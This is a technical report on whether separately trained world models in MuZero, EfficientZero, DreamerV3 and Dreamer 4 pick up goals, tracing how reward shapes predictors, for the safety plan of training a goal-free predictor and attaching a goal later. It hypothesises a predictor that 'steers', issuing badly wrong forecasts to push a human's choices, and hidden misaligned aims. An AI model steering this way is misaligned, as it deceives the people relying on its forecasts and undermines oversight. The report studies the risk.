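# Whether separately trained world models in reinforcement learning stay free of goals

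## What a world model is and what is being tested

In machine learning, a world model is a learned network that predicts future observations, its own future internal states, or future rewards, usually given the actions taken. A robot's world model might take in a camera image and a motor command and output the next camera image. Engineers mostly build world models for use inside agents, which are systems that choose actions. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 400 works, makes the usual distinction: a world model maps a state and an action to the next state, while an agent picks actions given a task and what it currently observes.

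In practice, researchers use the term "world model" more loosely. Computer-vision researchers often apply it to video generators, which they judge by how the frames look. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn to act from rewards, judge a world model by whether the agent using it does better at its task. Chu and colleagues also judge world models by the agent's performance, so their definition of a good predictor already depends partly on an agent's success.

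Some AI safety researchers hope to train a very capable predictor with no goals, then attach a goal of their choosing. Whether such a predictor stays free of goals can partly be tested, because agents with learned world models already exist. The main ones are MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, and the Dreamer series, which trains its policies inside a learned simulation. Video models that respond to a user's actions are a newer case.

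### A game on five squares

For example, suppose a game is played in a corridor of five squares, numbered 1 to 5, and a counter starts on square 2. Each turn the player moves the counter one square left or right. Square 1 holds a coin worth 1 point, square 5 holds a prize worth 10, and the game ends when the counter reaches either.

The *state* is the counter's position, and the *actions* are left and right. The *reward* is the number of points received on a given turn, which is zero on most turns. A *policy* is the part of an agent that chooses actions, such as "always right". *Value* is the total future reward expected from a state under a given policy. Researchers usually discount later rewards, for example by counting a point one turn later as 0.9 of a point. Under "always right", square 4 then has a value of 10 because the next move collects the prize, square 3 has a value of 9, and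 square 2 has a value of 8.1. Under "always left", square 2 has a value of 1. Value therefore depends on the policy as well as the square, so a network that learns values learns something about how the agent behaves.

A neural network is a large collection of adjustable numbers called weights. A *loss* is a number that measures how bad the network's output was, and the *gradient* is how much the loss would change if each weight were nudged slightly. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps to lower the loss. Suppose a network must forecast where the counter lands after "right" from square 3, and it gives square 4 a probability of 0.5. A common loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, here 0.69. Once training raises the probability to 0.9, the loss is 0.11. This is a *prediction loss*, which penalises wrong forecasts regardless of what the outcome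 was worth, so misplacing the counter next to the prize raises the loss as much as misplacing it next to the coin.

A model-free agent learns its policy directly from play, while a model-based agent also learns a world model and uses its forecasts. The core of the world model is the *dynamics model*, which maps a current state and an action to the next state. In environments richer than the corridor, the network first compresses images into a *latent state*, its internal summary of the situation, and makes its forecasts from that. A planner can run "left" and "right, right, right" through the model and compare the results, 1 and 8.1. Alternatively, the policy can practise on experience generated by the world model instead of the real environment, which is called *imagination training*.

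Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the basic loop. The current policy acts and adds the results to a store of data, the model trains on the store, the policy improves with the model's help, and the loop starts again. The usual training objective for the model is

$$\max_{\hat M}\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim\mathcal D}\big[\log \hat M(s'\mid s,a)\big],$$

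where $s$ is a state, $a$ an action, $s'$ the state that followed, $\mathcal D$ the store and $\hat M$ the model. Reward appears nowhere in it. The theoretical case for this objective is a bound on how far a policy's expected return in the model, $J_{\hat M}(\pi)$, can lie from its expected return in reality, $J_M(\pi)$:

$$|J_{\hat M}(\pi)-J_M(\pi)|\le \frac{\sqrt2\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\epsilon_{\hat M}}+\frac{2\sqrt2\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\epsilon_\pi}.$$

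Here $\gamma$ is the discount, $R_{\max}$ the largest reward, $\epsilon_{\hat M}$ the model's error on the states that the data-gathering policy visits, and $\epsilon_\pi$ the distance between that policy and the new one. The bound is very loose. With the corridor's discount of 0.9 and top reward of 10, a model error of 0.01 allows a gap of about 127 points, although the maximum score is 10. The second term is also a problem because it grows as the new policy moves away from the data-gathering policy, which is the purpose of training.

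In 2020, according to a survey by Wei and colleagues, Nathan Lambert and co-workers found that a model's accuracy often does not correlate with the return its agent earns, and named the problem "objective mismatch". The survey reviews 46 papers that try to fix it. The most common approach seeks *value equivalence*, meaning that a model yields the right values for a set of policies even if its states and transitions are wrong. Designers therefore have an engineering reason, separate from any views on safety, to let reward shape the predictor.

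### Predictor first, goal afterwards

The proposal starts from an argument in John Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) that any model with enough general predictive power must have human values embedded in it somewhere, because it has to predict the people who hold them. Those values are hard to locate. A molecule-by-molecule simulation of a forest contains every tree, but no part of it is labelled "tree". Trained networks are more encouraging, since researchers do find single neurons, or simple directions in a network's activity, that respond to trees. Wentworth gave about a 70% chance that systems trained for prediction end up with a similarly simple embedding of human values, and about a 10% chance to the full path, in which a later stage of training happens to use that embedding.

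In *Finding Goals in the World Model*, Jeremy Gillen and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into a design for an agent like EfficientZero, a relative of MuZero that learns from less data. They would train a world model scored only on how accurately it predicts observations. During training, separate programs would search the model for the computation that represents one particular person, the operator, and estimate that person's goals. The estimate favours simple goals that the operator's behaviour serves at least as well as nearly all randomly drawn policies would. The engineers would attach an action selector only once the estimate was good enough. The selector is a hand-written search for plans whose predicted results score well by the operator's goals.

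*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* (Thane Ruthenis, 2023) suggests a more drastic variant: take a trained agent, discard everything except a world model that researchers have learned to read, and train a new policy on top of it. This would remove any aims the old policy had formed. The target for the new policy could be human values, willingness to accept correction, or carrying out instructions as their author meant them. More recently, *My AGI safety research* (Steven Byrnes, 2025) lists a related approach, intervening directly on an AI's desires, as one of two general plans for alignment. One version of that plan is to find a concept such as "human flourishing" in the learned model and assign it a high value.

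In the strongest version of the proposal, a system learns the concept of what people care about through prediction, and engineers connect a goal to that concept while the system has no competing goal. Nobody has to write a formula for what people care about, or teach it through rewards that a clever system might game. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, provide a working example of knowledge that does nothing until something uses it. They gave OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent running GPT-6 Astra, the source code of various games and control tasks, which specified the reward rules along with the dynamics. Codex wrote policies that matched or beat conventional reinforcement learning with much less experience. Zhang and colleagues note that a known world model does not itself specify how to act, and this is plainly true of source code. But people wrote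 that code, while the safety proposal needs a trained network, and it is much harder to be sure what a trained network contains.

The plan fails if the predictor already has a goal of its own, because the action selector ranks possible courses of action by their forecast consequences. If a corridor model falsely forecasts a wall at square 3, the planner will go to the coin even when its own goal is correct. A predictor with a goal could distort forecasts in this way whenever that served its goal, and correcting the planner's goal would not help. The search for the operator's values relies on the same network, so it could go wrong too.

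Gillen and colleagues separate two cases. In the first, which they think is more likely, a world model simulates dangerous agents only because accurate prediction requires it. They expect to manage this by identifying the operator reliably. In the second, the world model itself stops aiming at accuracy and aims instead at something that merely performed well in training. They call this a major problem and are uncertain how likely it is. In closing notes to the same post, one of them reports now seeing misaligned aims inside the system as the approach's main problem.

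### Four properties under one name

"Goal-directed cognition" covers several things that need separate tests. Suppose a network is trained only to predict the next frame in recordings of a skilled player, Mira, in corridors where the coin and the prize change places from game to game. Its predictions are saved to a file that Mira never sees.

A world model needs little beyond training in prediction to *hold information about value*. Mira usually heads for the prize, so a latent state that tracks how many points lie in each direction improves the forecast. A researcher could read that quantity out of the network, but this would show only that the network had learned a useful fact about the game.

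*Modelling agents that exist in the world* is a further step. The network might represent getting points as Mira's goal, and so predict that she will head the other way when the prize moves to the other end.

*Internal search is* computation inside a network that compares possible futures before the network gives an output. On a new layout, the network might run both directions forward, find 8.1 against 1, and output "right, 95%", because Mira would make the same comparison. A planner that calls the world model a hundred times is also searching, but that search happens in the planner's code and isn't evidence of search inside the network. Good play doesn't prove that a player is searching either. *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, a forum post, quotes Rohin Shah's example of two noughts-and-crosses players that play identically. One works out each move with minimax, an algorithm that looks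 ahead through the possible replies, and the other looks up its moves in a giant table.

*Steering* means choosing outputs for their effects rather than their accuracy. The Mira network has value information, a model of an agent and internal search, but it does not steer, because it uses all three to make its forecast. Suppose Mira can now see the forecasts on a screen. She goes left 10% of the time without a forecast, and 40% of the time when the screen reads "left, 90%". That forecast is badly wrong. If the network outputs it anyway because it makes Mira more likely to go left, the network is steering.

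A predictor becomes an agent in the full sense when it ranks possible futures, uses that ranking to search among them, and chooses its outputs to bring about the highest-ranked one. A model of other agents would make it more effective but is not required. A cruder sort of agent can act from trained habit without search, and in a reply to the forum post, Shah points out that powerful model-free game players still look fairly goal-directed. Shah also treats goal-directedness as a smooth spectrum, which seems right and is a reason to measure the four properties separately.

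A world model has *optimistic dynamics* if it predicts high-reward outcomes more often than they happen. This is easy to mistake for steering. If the network predicts that Mira will reach the prize in 60% of games and she reaches it in 50%, something related to value has distorted its predictions. A training set with too many of Mira's good games would cause this even if the network had no goal.

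### Four ways for value to get in

A *value-shaped signal* is any influence on the world model's training that depends on reward, value or the agent's choices. Such signals can enter training in four ways, only some of which appear in a training formula.

On the *gradient route*, reward, value or policy losses change the world model's weights directly. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, which starts with video prediction alone and then adds losses for predicting actions and rewards while the same network continues to train. Programmers can close this route with a *stop-gradient*, an instruction in the training code that keeps a loss from changing a chosen part of the network.

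On the *data route*, the policy or a filter for success determines which experience the world model learns from. For example, if the policy always goes right from square 2, the model gets no data on what happens on square 1. Chu and colleagues count this selection as a benefit because the experience an agent gathers makes the model more accurate where decisions depend on it, and they are surely right for ordinary engineering.

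The *input route* is open when the world model receives the current task or goal and can change its forecasts in response. A model that receives the instruction "get the prize" along with the frame could learn to forecast prizes whenever those words appear. Dreamer 4 prevents this by blocking the rest of the network from reading the task signal, though the task signal can still read from the rest of the network.

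In the *selection route*, reward influences the world model because developers keep the model designs and settings that gave the highest reward. If a laboratory trains twenty models on pure prediction and keeps the one whose agent scored best, reward has affected which model it keeps, even though the models' training losses don't include reward. Wentworth describes deep learning in general as researchers trying architectures and using whatever seems to work.

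### What each kind of evidence can establish

Published losses and training procedures show the routes by which reward can shape a world model during training. For example, a reader can work out whether the gradient of the reward loss reaches a given weight without running the system. But the loss alone doesn't show what the weights compute after a million training steps.

*General agents need world models* (2025) proves that sufficiently general agents contain world models. It gives an algorithm that recovers an approximate model of the environment from the policy of any agent whose shortfall from the best possible performance stays within a bound. The approximation improves as the agent gets better or can achieve more complex goals. The proof covers every agent that meets its assumptions, including agents nobody has built. It doesn't address the reverse question of whether capable world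 models contain agents, which is what the safety proposal depends on.

Controlled experiments train the same system with and without one signal. They can show that the signal caused a difference and how large the difference was for that system at that size. Most report the agent's score. If adding a value loss raises the score, we learn that the loss helped, but very little about how it affected the forecasts.

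Inspecting trained networks is the only direct way to look for internal search. If researchers can read a quantity out of a latent state, the information is present there. To show that the network uses it, they have to change the quantity and see whether the output changes to match. Finding no search is only weak evidence that there is none, since the tools may have missed it.

Watching a video model's output can reveal biases, such as robot grasps that succeed more often in the generated videos than on the real robot. But observation alone isn't enough to determine whether a bias comes from unbalanced training data or from something else, such as a goal. Similarly, someone watching a program play noughts and crosses can't tell whether it computes its moves with minimax or looks them up in a table.

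We have to rely on argument for predictors far stronger than any researchers have examined. An argument can identify a mechanism or expose a hidden assumption, but the probabilities people attach to it are personal estimates. In *Research Agenda*, Ruthenis (2025) proposed building an "inert" world model with no policy on top. One commenter replied that a good world model needs an agent that cares about something, to decide what is worth finding out. Another objected that modelling the world means modelling the agents in it, some of which might act on the suspicion that they are inside a simulation.

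## How MuZero trains its model

During training, reward, value and the agent's own choices all shape the world model that MuZero uses to plan. Its predecessor at DeepMind, AlphaZero, reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi by searching through possible moves with a perfect simulator of the rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the simulator with a trained neural network. MuZero matched AlphaZero at all three games and set a record average score across 57 Atari video games.

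### From observation to move

MuZero has three learned functions. The representation function $h$ turns the observations so far into a latent state. The dynamics function $g$ takes a latent state and a candidate action, and outputs a reward and the next latent state. The prediction function $f$ reads a latent state and outputs a policy $\mathbf p$, which is a probability for each action, and a value $v$:

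$$s^0=h(o_1,\dots,o_t),\qquad r^k,s^k=g(s^{k-1},a^k),\qquad \mathbf p^k,v^k=f(s^k).$$

The index $k$ counts imagined steps, so $s^3$ is the latent state after three imagined actions. In a diagram, the world model ($h$ and $g$) looks separate from the policy and value outputs ($f$).

Before each move, MuZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of imagined futures one branch at a time. The latent state for the current position is the root. Each simulation walks down from there, and at every node it takes the action with the highest score

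$$Q(s,a)+c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

Here $Q$ is the average return found so far through that action, rescaled to between 0 and 1. $P$ is the probability the policy gave the action, $N$ counts visits, and $c$ starts near 1.25 and grows very slowly. Suppose nine simulations have passed through square 2 of the corridor. Six went right, where the average return is 0.8 and the policy probability is 0.6. Three went left, where the average return is 0.3 and the policy probability is 0.4. Right scores 1.12 and left 0.68, so the tenth simulation goes right. When a simulation reaches the edge of the tree, MuZero calls $g$ and $f$ once each, adds a node, and passes the estimated return back up the path. It runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari.

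MuZero then samples an action with probability proportional to $N^{1/T}$, where $N$ is the action's visit count at the root and $T$ is a temperature. If 45 of 50 simulations began with "right", the agent goes right 90% of the time at $T=1$ and about 99% of the time at $T=0.5$. In Atari, $T$ is lowered in stages during training, which makes play less exploratory.

The search code checks for legal moves only at the root. Deeper in the search tree, a simulation can include illegal moves, but the network soon learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occur in its training games. Some of MuZero's knowledge of the rules is therefore in its policy output, not its dynamics function.

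### The loss

For each training example, the program picks a position from a stored game, applies $h$ once, and then applies $g$ five times, feeding in the actions that the agent really took. It compares every output with a target:

$$\ell_t(\theta)=\sum_{k=0}^{K}\Big[\ell^r(u_{t+k},r_t^k)+\ell^v(z_{t+k},v_t^k)+\ell^p(\pi_{t+k},\mathbf p_t^k)\Big]+c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$

$K$ is 5, and $\theta$ stands for all the weights in the three functions. The last term penalizes large weights, and its $c$ is a separate constant.

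The reward target $u$ is the reward that the environment gave. The policy target $\pi$ is the share of visits that each action received when MuZero searched from that position, so it records the agent's own considered choice. The value target $z$ adds up the next $n$ real rewards and then a discounted search estimate $\nu$ of everything after them:

$$z_t=u_{t+1}+\gamma u_{t+2}+\dots+\gamma^{n-1}u_{t+n}+\gamma^n\nu_{t+n}.$$

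In Atari, $n$ is 10. In board games, the value target is the final result, and Schrittwieser and colleagues leave out the reward term. In Go, MuZero's dynamics function therefore learns only from who won and the move probabilities the search produced.

MuZero's training loss has no term that compares a predicted latent state with anything, as *Self-Consistent Models and Values* (2021) points out. Schrittwieser and colleagues intended this, because they wanted the agent to be free to "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics that lead to most accurate planning". If the corridor's wallpaper changed colour every turn, a model trained to predict images would have to learn the colours, while MuZero's could ignore them without increasing its loss. This is the idea behind value equivalence.

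### One training step in the corridor

In this example segment, the counter starts on square 2, moves right to 3 and then to 4, and would collect the prize on the next move. We use $K=2$ and $n=1$ to keep the example short. When the agent played this game, its search gave square 3 a value of 6 and square 4 a value of 8. With a discount of 0.9, the value targets are 5.4 for square 2, 7.2 for square 3 and 10 for square 4. The forecasts in the table are invented.

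| Loss term | Forecast | Target | Changes $h$ | Changes $g$ | Changes $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy at square 2 | right 50% | right 80% | yes | no | yes |
| Value at square 2 | 5 | 5.4 | yes | no | yes |
| Reward, first move | 1 | 0 | yes | yes | no |
| Policy at square 3 | right 60% | right 90% | yes | yes | yes |
| Value at square 3 | 6 | 7.2 | yes | yes | yes |
| Reward, second move | 0.5 | 0 | yes | yes | no |
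| Policy at square 4 | right 70% | right 96% | yes | yes | yes |
| Value at square 4 | 7 | 10 | yes | yes | yes |

Six of the eight terms change the dynamics function, and four of those six concern policy or value. In the last row, the forecast of 7 is too low, so the update adjusts $f$ to give this latent state a higher value and adjusts $g$ to produce a latent state to which $f$ will give a higher value. A forecast of 13 would have pushed both the other way, so the update doesn't make the model optimistic. The policy terms similarly train $g$ to produce states from which $f$ can predict what the agent's search would choose one or two moves later.

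MuZero's training code shrinks some of these gradients. It divides each loss by $K$ and halves the gradient at the start of the dynamics function, so that updates stay a similar size however many steps it unrolls. Neither measure blocks a gradient completely, as a stop-gradient would. Blocking was an option, as in Muesli, a related DeepMind agent with an additional policy loss that does not update its model.

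Surveys often list MuZero beside systems whose models learn from prediction alone. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026), for instance, presents it as a "latent world model" that learns the environment's dynamics from interaction, though it also explains that policy and value targets from the search guide the model's training. The label is fair, since $g$ predicts rewards and future internal states. But He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, stress that MuZero never trains its model to predict the next state or observation. In this report's terms, goals can enter the model freely through the gradient route.

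MuZero is a poor test of the plan to train a predictor first and attach a goal later. If researchers found something like goal pursuit in its dynamics function, advocates of the plan could fairly reply that MuZero trains that function to help predict rewards, values and actions, and that their predictor would never be trained that way. Finding no goal pursuit would be mildly reassuring, because a pure predictor would be under less pressure to develop it.

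### How search and model train each other

MuZero trains its model on policy targets that come from a search using that same model. Schrittwieser and colleagues ran game-playing and training in parallel. Some processors played games with a recent copy of the network, refreshed every 1,000 training steps, and stored the positions, rewards, visit counts and search values. Others trained the network on samples from that store. Each update changes the network's latent states, policies and values, so later searches visit different branches and produce different targets.

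The search also affects the model through the data route, because it picks the moves in the stored games. Suppose an early corridor model wrongly gives low values to everything to the right of square 2. The search mostly visits "left", so the agent plays left and collects the coin. The policy target then favors "left" too, and the model gets little experience that could correct it. MuZero mixes random noise into the policy at the root during board-game training, and samples its moves from the visit counts, so it sometimes tries the neglected action. Real rewards and results can also correct the model's errors, but only where the agent goes.

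*λ-models* (2023) shows that in a partly random environment, using MuZero's loss to train the value function and the model together can leave both wrong, because each update makes them depend on each other.

The MuZero Reanalyze variant strengthens the loop by returning to old games and searching their positions again with the latest network. The fresh visit counts replace the old policy targets in 80% of updates, and a recent copy of the network supplies new value estimates. If the new estimate for square 4 is 9.5 instead of 8, the target for square 3 rises from 7.2 to 8.55, although the recorded game is unchanged. The dynamics function can therefore learn different things from the same recording as the agent's preferences change, whereas under an ordinary prediction loss on images, the target for a recorded frame stays fixed. With 200 million frames of experience per game, MuZero Reanalyze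 reached a median of 731% of the human score, against 431% for the best earlier agent at that amount of data. It also changed some other settings, such as how often it reused each position.

### Putting prediction back in

MuZero needed a great deal of experience. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021), which introduced EfficientZero, attributes this partly to training signals that gave the dynamics function too little to learn from. Rewards are single numbers and often zero, value targets are noisy, and policy targets depend on a search that uses the half-trained model.

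Their agent, EfficientZero, adds a *consistency loss*. After the agent takes action $a_t$, the program encodes the next real screen as $s_{t+1}=h(o_{t+1})$ and compares it with the state that the model predicted, $\hat s_{t+1}=g(s_t,a_t)$:

$$\ell^{\text{cons}}=-\cos\!\big(\mathrm{sg}[P_1(s_{t+1})],\;P_2(P_1(\hat s_{t+1}))\big).$$

$P_1$ and $P_2$ are small extra networks, and the cosine is 1 when its two inputs point in the same direction. The stop-gradient, $\mathrm{sg}$, prevents this loss from moving the target towards the forecast. The reward, policy and value losses still reach $h$ and $g$, so reward still influences the model. The consistency loss has a weight of 2, against 1 each for reward and policy and 0.25 for value, but these weights don't measure how much each loss contributes to the final gradient.

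Ye and colleagues tested EfficientZero with and without the new consistency loss on 26 Atari games, with about two hours of play in each. Its average score was 194% of the human level with the loss and 88% without it, and removing the loss lowered scores in 21 games. They also froze the trained networks and fitted a decoder to turn latent states back into screens. States predicted several steps ahead gave recognisable screens only if the network had trained with the consistency loss.

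The consistency loss moves the model part of the way back towards prediction. It trains the model to predict the agent's own encoding of the screen, but the reward, value and policy losses help determine what that encoding contains. If $h$ has learned to leave out the wallpaper, the consistency loss won't necessarily bring it back. The predicted states can also match the encoded ones poorly. *LightZero* (2023), a benchmark of MuZero-style agents, found that the two stayed relatively far apart in noughts and crosses.

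Gillen and colleagues based their safety design on EfficientZero. To train the world model on accuracy alone, they would have to stop three of EfficientZero's four main losses from reaching it. EfficientZero also moves further from accuracy-only training than MuZero does, by redoing the search for 99% of its policy targets and using new searches for its value targets too.

*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) keeps its predecessor's four losses, trains every part jointly, and outperforms DreamerV3 on 50 of 66 tasks. It also introduces value targets averaged over futures simulated during search, so errors in the model can enter the targets that train it. *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), which builds on EfficientZero V2, warns that these value estimates may be less accurate early in training or on old data.

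*UniZero* (2024) replaces MuZero's step-by-step dynamics network with a transformer, which can look back over earlier states and actions. Its target for the next latent state comes from a slowly updated average of past encoders. This makes the target steadier but no less shaped by reward. Adding a decoder to reconstruct the screen made almost no difference to its scores. In *One Model for All Tasks*, Pu, Niu and colleagues (2025) extend the design to many games at once, with the same four kinds of loss acting on shared weights. They note that the dynamics, reward and policy losses can conflict even within a single task. When that happens, a change that improves the forecast of the next state makes the policy or reward output worse, and the trained weights are a compromise between them.

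Work in 2026 has not moved steadily towards prediction either. *Scaling Tasks, Not Samples* (2026) trains one agent on many humanoid control tasks and feeds a code for the current task into the dynamics function, so goals can also enter the model through its input. In the paper's ablations, the code was especially useful in the dynamics function and the reward model. The code may carry information about real differences in physics between tasks, but it also identifies the objective the agent is pursuing.

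*Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and colleagues, 2026) describes COMET, a robotics and video-game agent that takes the largest step towards prediction. An encoder first learns, without rewards, to split images into objects, using images gathered by a random policy. Its weights are then frozen, and COMET's transformer is trained to predict how the encoder will describe each object at the next step. Freezing the encoder prevents the agent's changing preferences from altering the prediction target, which they could do in EfficientZero and UniZero.

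Reward, policy and value losses still train COMET's transformer, which makes the forecasts. COMET's training games also come from the search. The team used different encoders for different tasks, and if they chose them by score, that selection may be another way for goals to influence the model. To get the kind of predictor the safety proposal calls for, they would have to block the gradients from those three losses at the transformer's output, so that only the error in the predicted objects changes its weights.

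## How the Dreamer systems train theirs

In DreamerV3, the loss that trains the policy never changes the world model, but other losses that depend on reward do. DreamerV3's successor, Dreamer 4, is among the existing systems closest to the plan of training a predictor first and adding a goal later.

### DreamerV3's latent state and losses

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, used one fixed configuration for more than 150 tasks. They ranged from Atari games and simulated robots to Minecraft, where a player gathers materials and makes tools in a world of blocks. DreamerV3's latent state has two parts. The recurrent state $h$ is a memory of the game so far, and the stochastic state $z$ is a set of discrete variables that describe the current observation $x$. Three functions connect them:

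$$h_t=f(h_{t-1},z_{t-1},a_{t-1}),\qquad z_t\sim q(z_t\mid h_t,x_t),\qquad \hat z_t\sim p(\hat z_t\mid h_t).$$

Suppose the counter in the corridor moves right from square 3. The sequence model $f$ updates the memory $h$ with the last state and action. The encoder $q$ then computes $z$ from the memory and the new screen, while the dynamics predictor $p$ predicts $z$ from the memory alone. Three other components use both $h$ and $z$: a decoder reconstructs the screen, a reward predictor predicts the points, and a continuation predictor predicts whether the game goes on.

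The world model trains on

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{pred}}+\mathcal L_{\text{dyn}}+0.1\,\mathcal L_{\text{rep}},$$

$$\mathcal L_{\text{pred}}=-\ln p(x_t\mid h_t,z_t)-\ln p(r_t\mid h_t,z_t)-\ln p(c_t\mid h_t,z_t),$$

$$\mathcal L_{\text{dyn}}=\max\!\big(1,\mathrm{KL}[\mathrm{sg}(q)\,\Vert\,p]\big),\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{rep}}=\max\!\big(1,\mathrm{KL}[q\,\Vert\,\mathrm{sg}(p)]\big).$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward and $c_t$ is 1 if the game continues and 0 if it ends. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The dynamics loss moves the predictor's output towards the encoder's description. The representation loss, which has a tenth of the weight, moves the encoder towards descriptions that are easier to predict.

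Neither loss can fall below 1. If the encoder is certain that the counter is on square 4 and the predictor gives that a probability of 0.2, the divergence is 1.61. Once the probability passes 0.37, the divergence falls below 1, but both losses stay at 1 and their gradients are zero. Hafner and colleagues added this limit so that training would then focus on the prediction loss, which includes a term for reward.

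Reward prediction and reconstruction have the same weight in the training loss, but reconstruction probably influences the model more because it involves far more numbers. A Minecraft screen in DreamerV3 consists of 12,288 numbers, while the reward is a single number that is zero on most steps.

### Learning to act in imagination

Two more networks turn these forecasts into behaviour. The *actor* is DreamerV3's policy, and the *critic* estimates value. Training starts from latent states in stored experience, and the actor then chooses actions inside the world model for 16 steps. The sequence model and dynamics predictor supply each new state, the reward predictor supplies the rewards, and the critic estimates the return beyond the last step. Training makes actions more likely if they led to a higher return than the critic estimated, and less likely if they led to a lower one. A small bonus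 keeps the actor's choices varied.

Dreamer looks ahead only during training. In the real environment, the actor picks each action directly from the latent state, without the search that MuZero runs before every move.

The critic also trains on stored real experience, with a weight of 0.3, compared with 1 for imagined experience. Hafner and colleagues added this for environments whose rewards are hard to predict. The target for a stored state combines the recorded rewards that followed it with the returns the current actor gets by continuing in imagination.

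### Which losses reach the world model

The actor's loss does not reach the world model, because imagined games start from detached copies of the latent states, with a stop-gradient that keeps gradients from passing back through them. The same stop-gradient blocks the critic's loss on imagined experience.

Reward prediction helps train the world model. Its gradient flows from the reward predictor back through $h$ and $z$ into the sequence model and the encoder, training them to keep whatever helps predict reward. The dynamics predictor does not receive this gradient, because during training the reward predictor uses the encoder's $z$ rather than the dynamics predictor's estimate of it. However, reward still influences the dynamics predictor indirectly, because it helps shape both the predictor's input, the memory $h$, and its target, the encoder's $z$.

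The replayed critic loss is easy to miss. Hafner and colleagues write the critic's loss as a function of the critic's own weights, so a reader might conclude that it changes nothing else. But one of their experiments stops the "reward and value prediction gradients" from shaping the model's representations, which makes sense only if value gradients normally shape them. (The same experiment found that performance rests mainly on reconstruction.)

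Two other sources confirm that the critic's loss can train the world model's representation. According to PyTorch's *DreamerV3 in a nutshell*, a guide to a separate implementation, the public code maintained by DreamerV3's developers fits the critic to real stored sequences. This loss also trains the latent representation because gradients flow back through the loss's inputs. PyTorch's own version has a setting that blocks these gradients by detaching the world model's output. The setting is on by default, and users have to turn it off for the critic to train the representation.

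Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) provide a second confirmation in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*. They rebuilt DreamerV3's training for their own experiments and described every gradient. In ordinary training, their reward loss and replayed critic loss both update the world model, the latter with the same weight of 0.3. The losses from imagined experience never update it.

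| Loss | Weight | Experience | Changes encoder and sequence model | Changes dynamics predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 1 | real | yes | no |
| Reward | 1 | real | yes | no |
| Continuation | 1 | real | yes | no |
| Dynamics | 1 | real | yes | yes |
| Representation | 0.1 | real | yes | no |
| Critic, replayed | 0.3 | real | yes | no |
| Critic, imagined | 1 | imagined | no | no |
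| Actor | 1 | imagined | no | no |

The replayed critic loss matters more for the safety question than its weight suggests, because its target depends on the agent's current policy. For example, a recording might contain a move from square 2 to square 3. If the current actor would go right from square 3, that square is worth 9 and, ignoring the blending of estimates over several steps, the target for square 2 is 8.1. If the current actor would turn back for the coin, square 3 is worth 0.9 and the target is 0.81. The value target for an old recording therefore changes with the policy, as in MuZero Reanalyze, while the reward target stays the same.

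DreamerV3's actor also shapes the world model through the data it collects. The agent starts each training batch with recent experience and fills the rest with random samples from its replay buffer. Sampling uniformly doesn't remove the actor's influence, since the actor's choices determined what experience went into the buffer.

Keller and colleagues show how much rewards can affect a world model solely through the data the agent collects. They removed task reward from the world model's losses by detaching the reward predictor and switching off the replayed critic loss. A separate actor explored to maximize one of 24 *intrinsic* rewards, such as a bonus for reaching states that a small network predicted badly. They also blocked the gradients from these rewards, so each reward could affect the world model only through that data.

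They then trained a new actor for the real task inside each finished model. In Craftax, a game of gathering and crafting, the best combination reached 51% of the score of an agent trained on the task from the start. Many of the other bonuses gave no advantage over data from random actions. The prediction losses were the same for every bonus, so the experience the agent collected greatly affected how useful the model was. But these scores measure usefulness for only one task, and a model could score badly because its training data lacked part of the game, even if it represented the rest without distortion.

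DreamerV3's world model takes no task description as input, so a goal can't enter it that way. In Minecraft, part of the input comes close to a task description, because the observation includes the highest number of each item that the agent has held so far. Hafner and colleagues included these counts so that the agent could tell which of the 12 milestones it had already reached, since each is rewarded only once per game. The counts are facts about the past, and the model needs them to predict the next reward accurately.

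Goals could enter the world model through the selection of its design. The design had to perform well across many tasks without adjustment, and Hafner and colleagues say they chose parts of the world model's loss for that reason, including the lower limit of 1 and the small weight on the representation loss.

### Dreamer 4 starts with video

Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4 on 2,541 hours of Minecraft play recorded by human contractors, and never let it practise in the game. It mined diamonds in a small share of its test games, which no agent trained only on recordings had done before.

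In phase one, a network called a tokenizer learns to compress video frames into short lists of numbers and to restore the frames from them. The developers make this harder by hiding up to 90% of the patches in a frame during training. They then freeze the tokenizer, as COMET's team did with its encoder, so the description of a frame can't change later.

A transformer with 1.6 billion weights then learns to predict the compressed frames. Training mixes random noise into each frame, and the transformer has to recover the clean version from the noisy frame, the frames before it and the player's mouse and keyboard actions. In the simplest case, the loss is the squared distance between the recovered frame and the true one. To generate a new frame, the transformer starts from pure noise and cleans it in four steps.

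A second form of the loss trains the transformer to take such large steps. The transformer takes two smaller steps, and their combined result becomes the target for one larger step. A stop-gradient keeps that target fixed. Neither form of the loss includes reward, value or the task, so goals cannot enter the model through gradients or inputs during phase one.

The agent doesn't choose the recordings either, although the human players had goals. A predictor trained on their play gets more examples of what people do in Minecraft than of what they avoid. In a smaller test with robot videos, some recordings came from a policy trained by reinforcement learning, so another agent's rewards had influenced the data. Hafner and colleagues note that this collection includes failures as well as successes.

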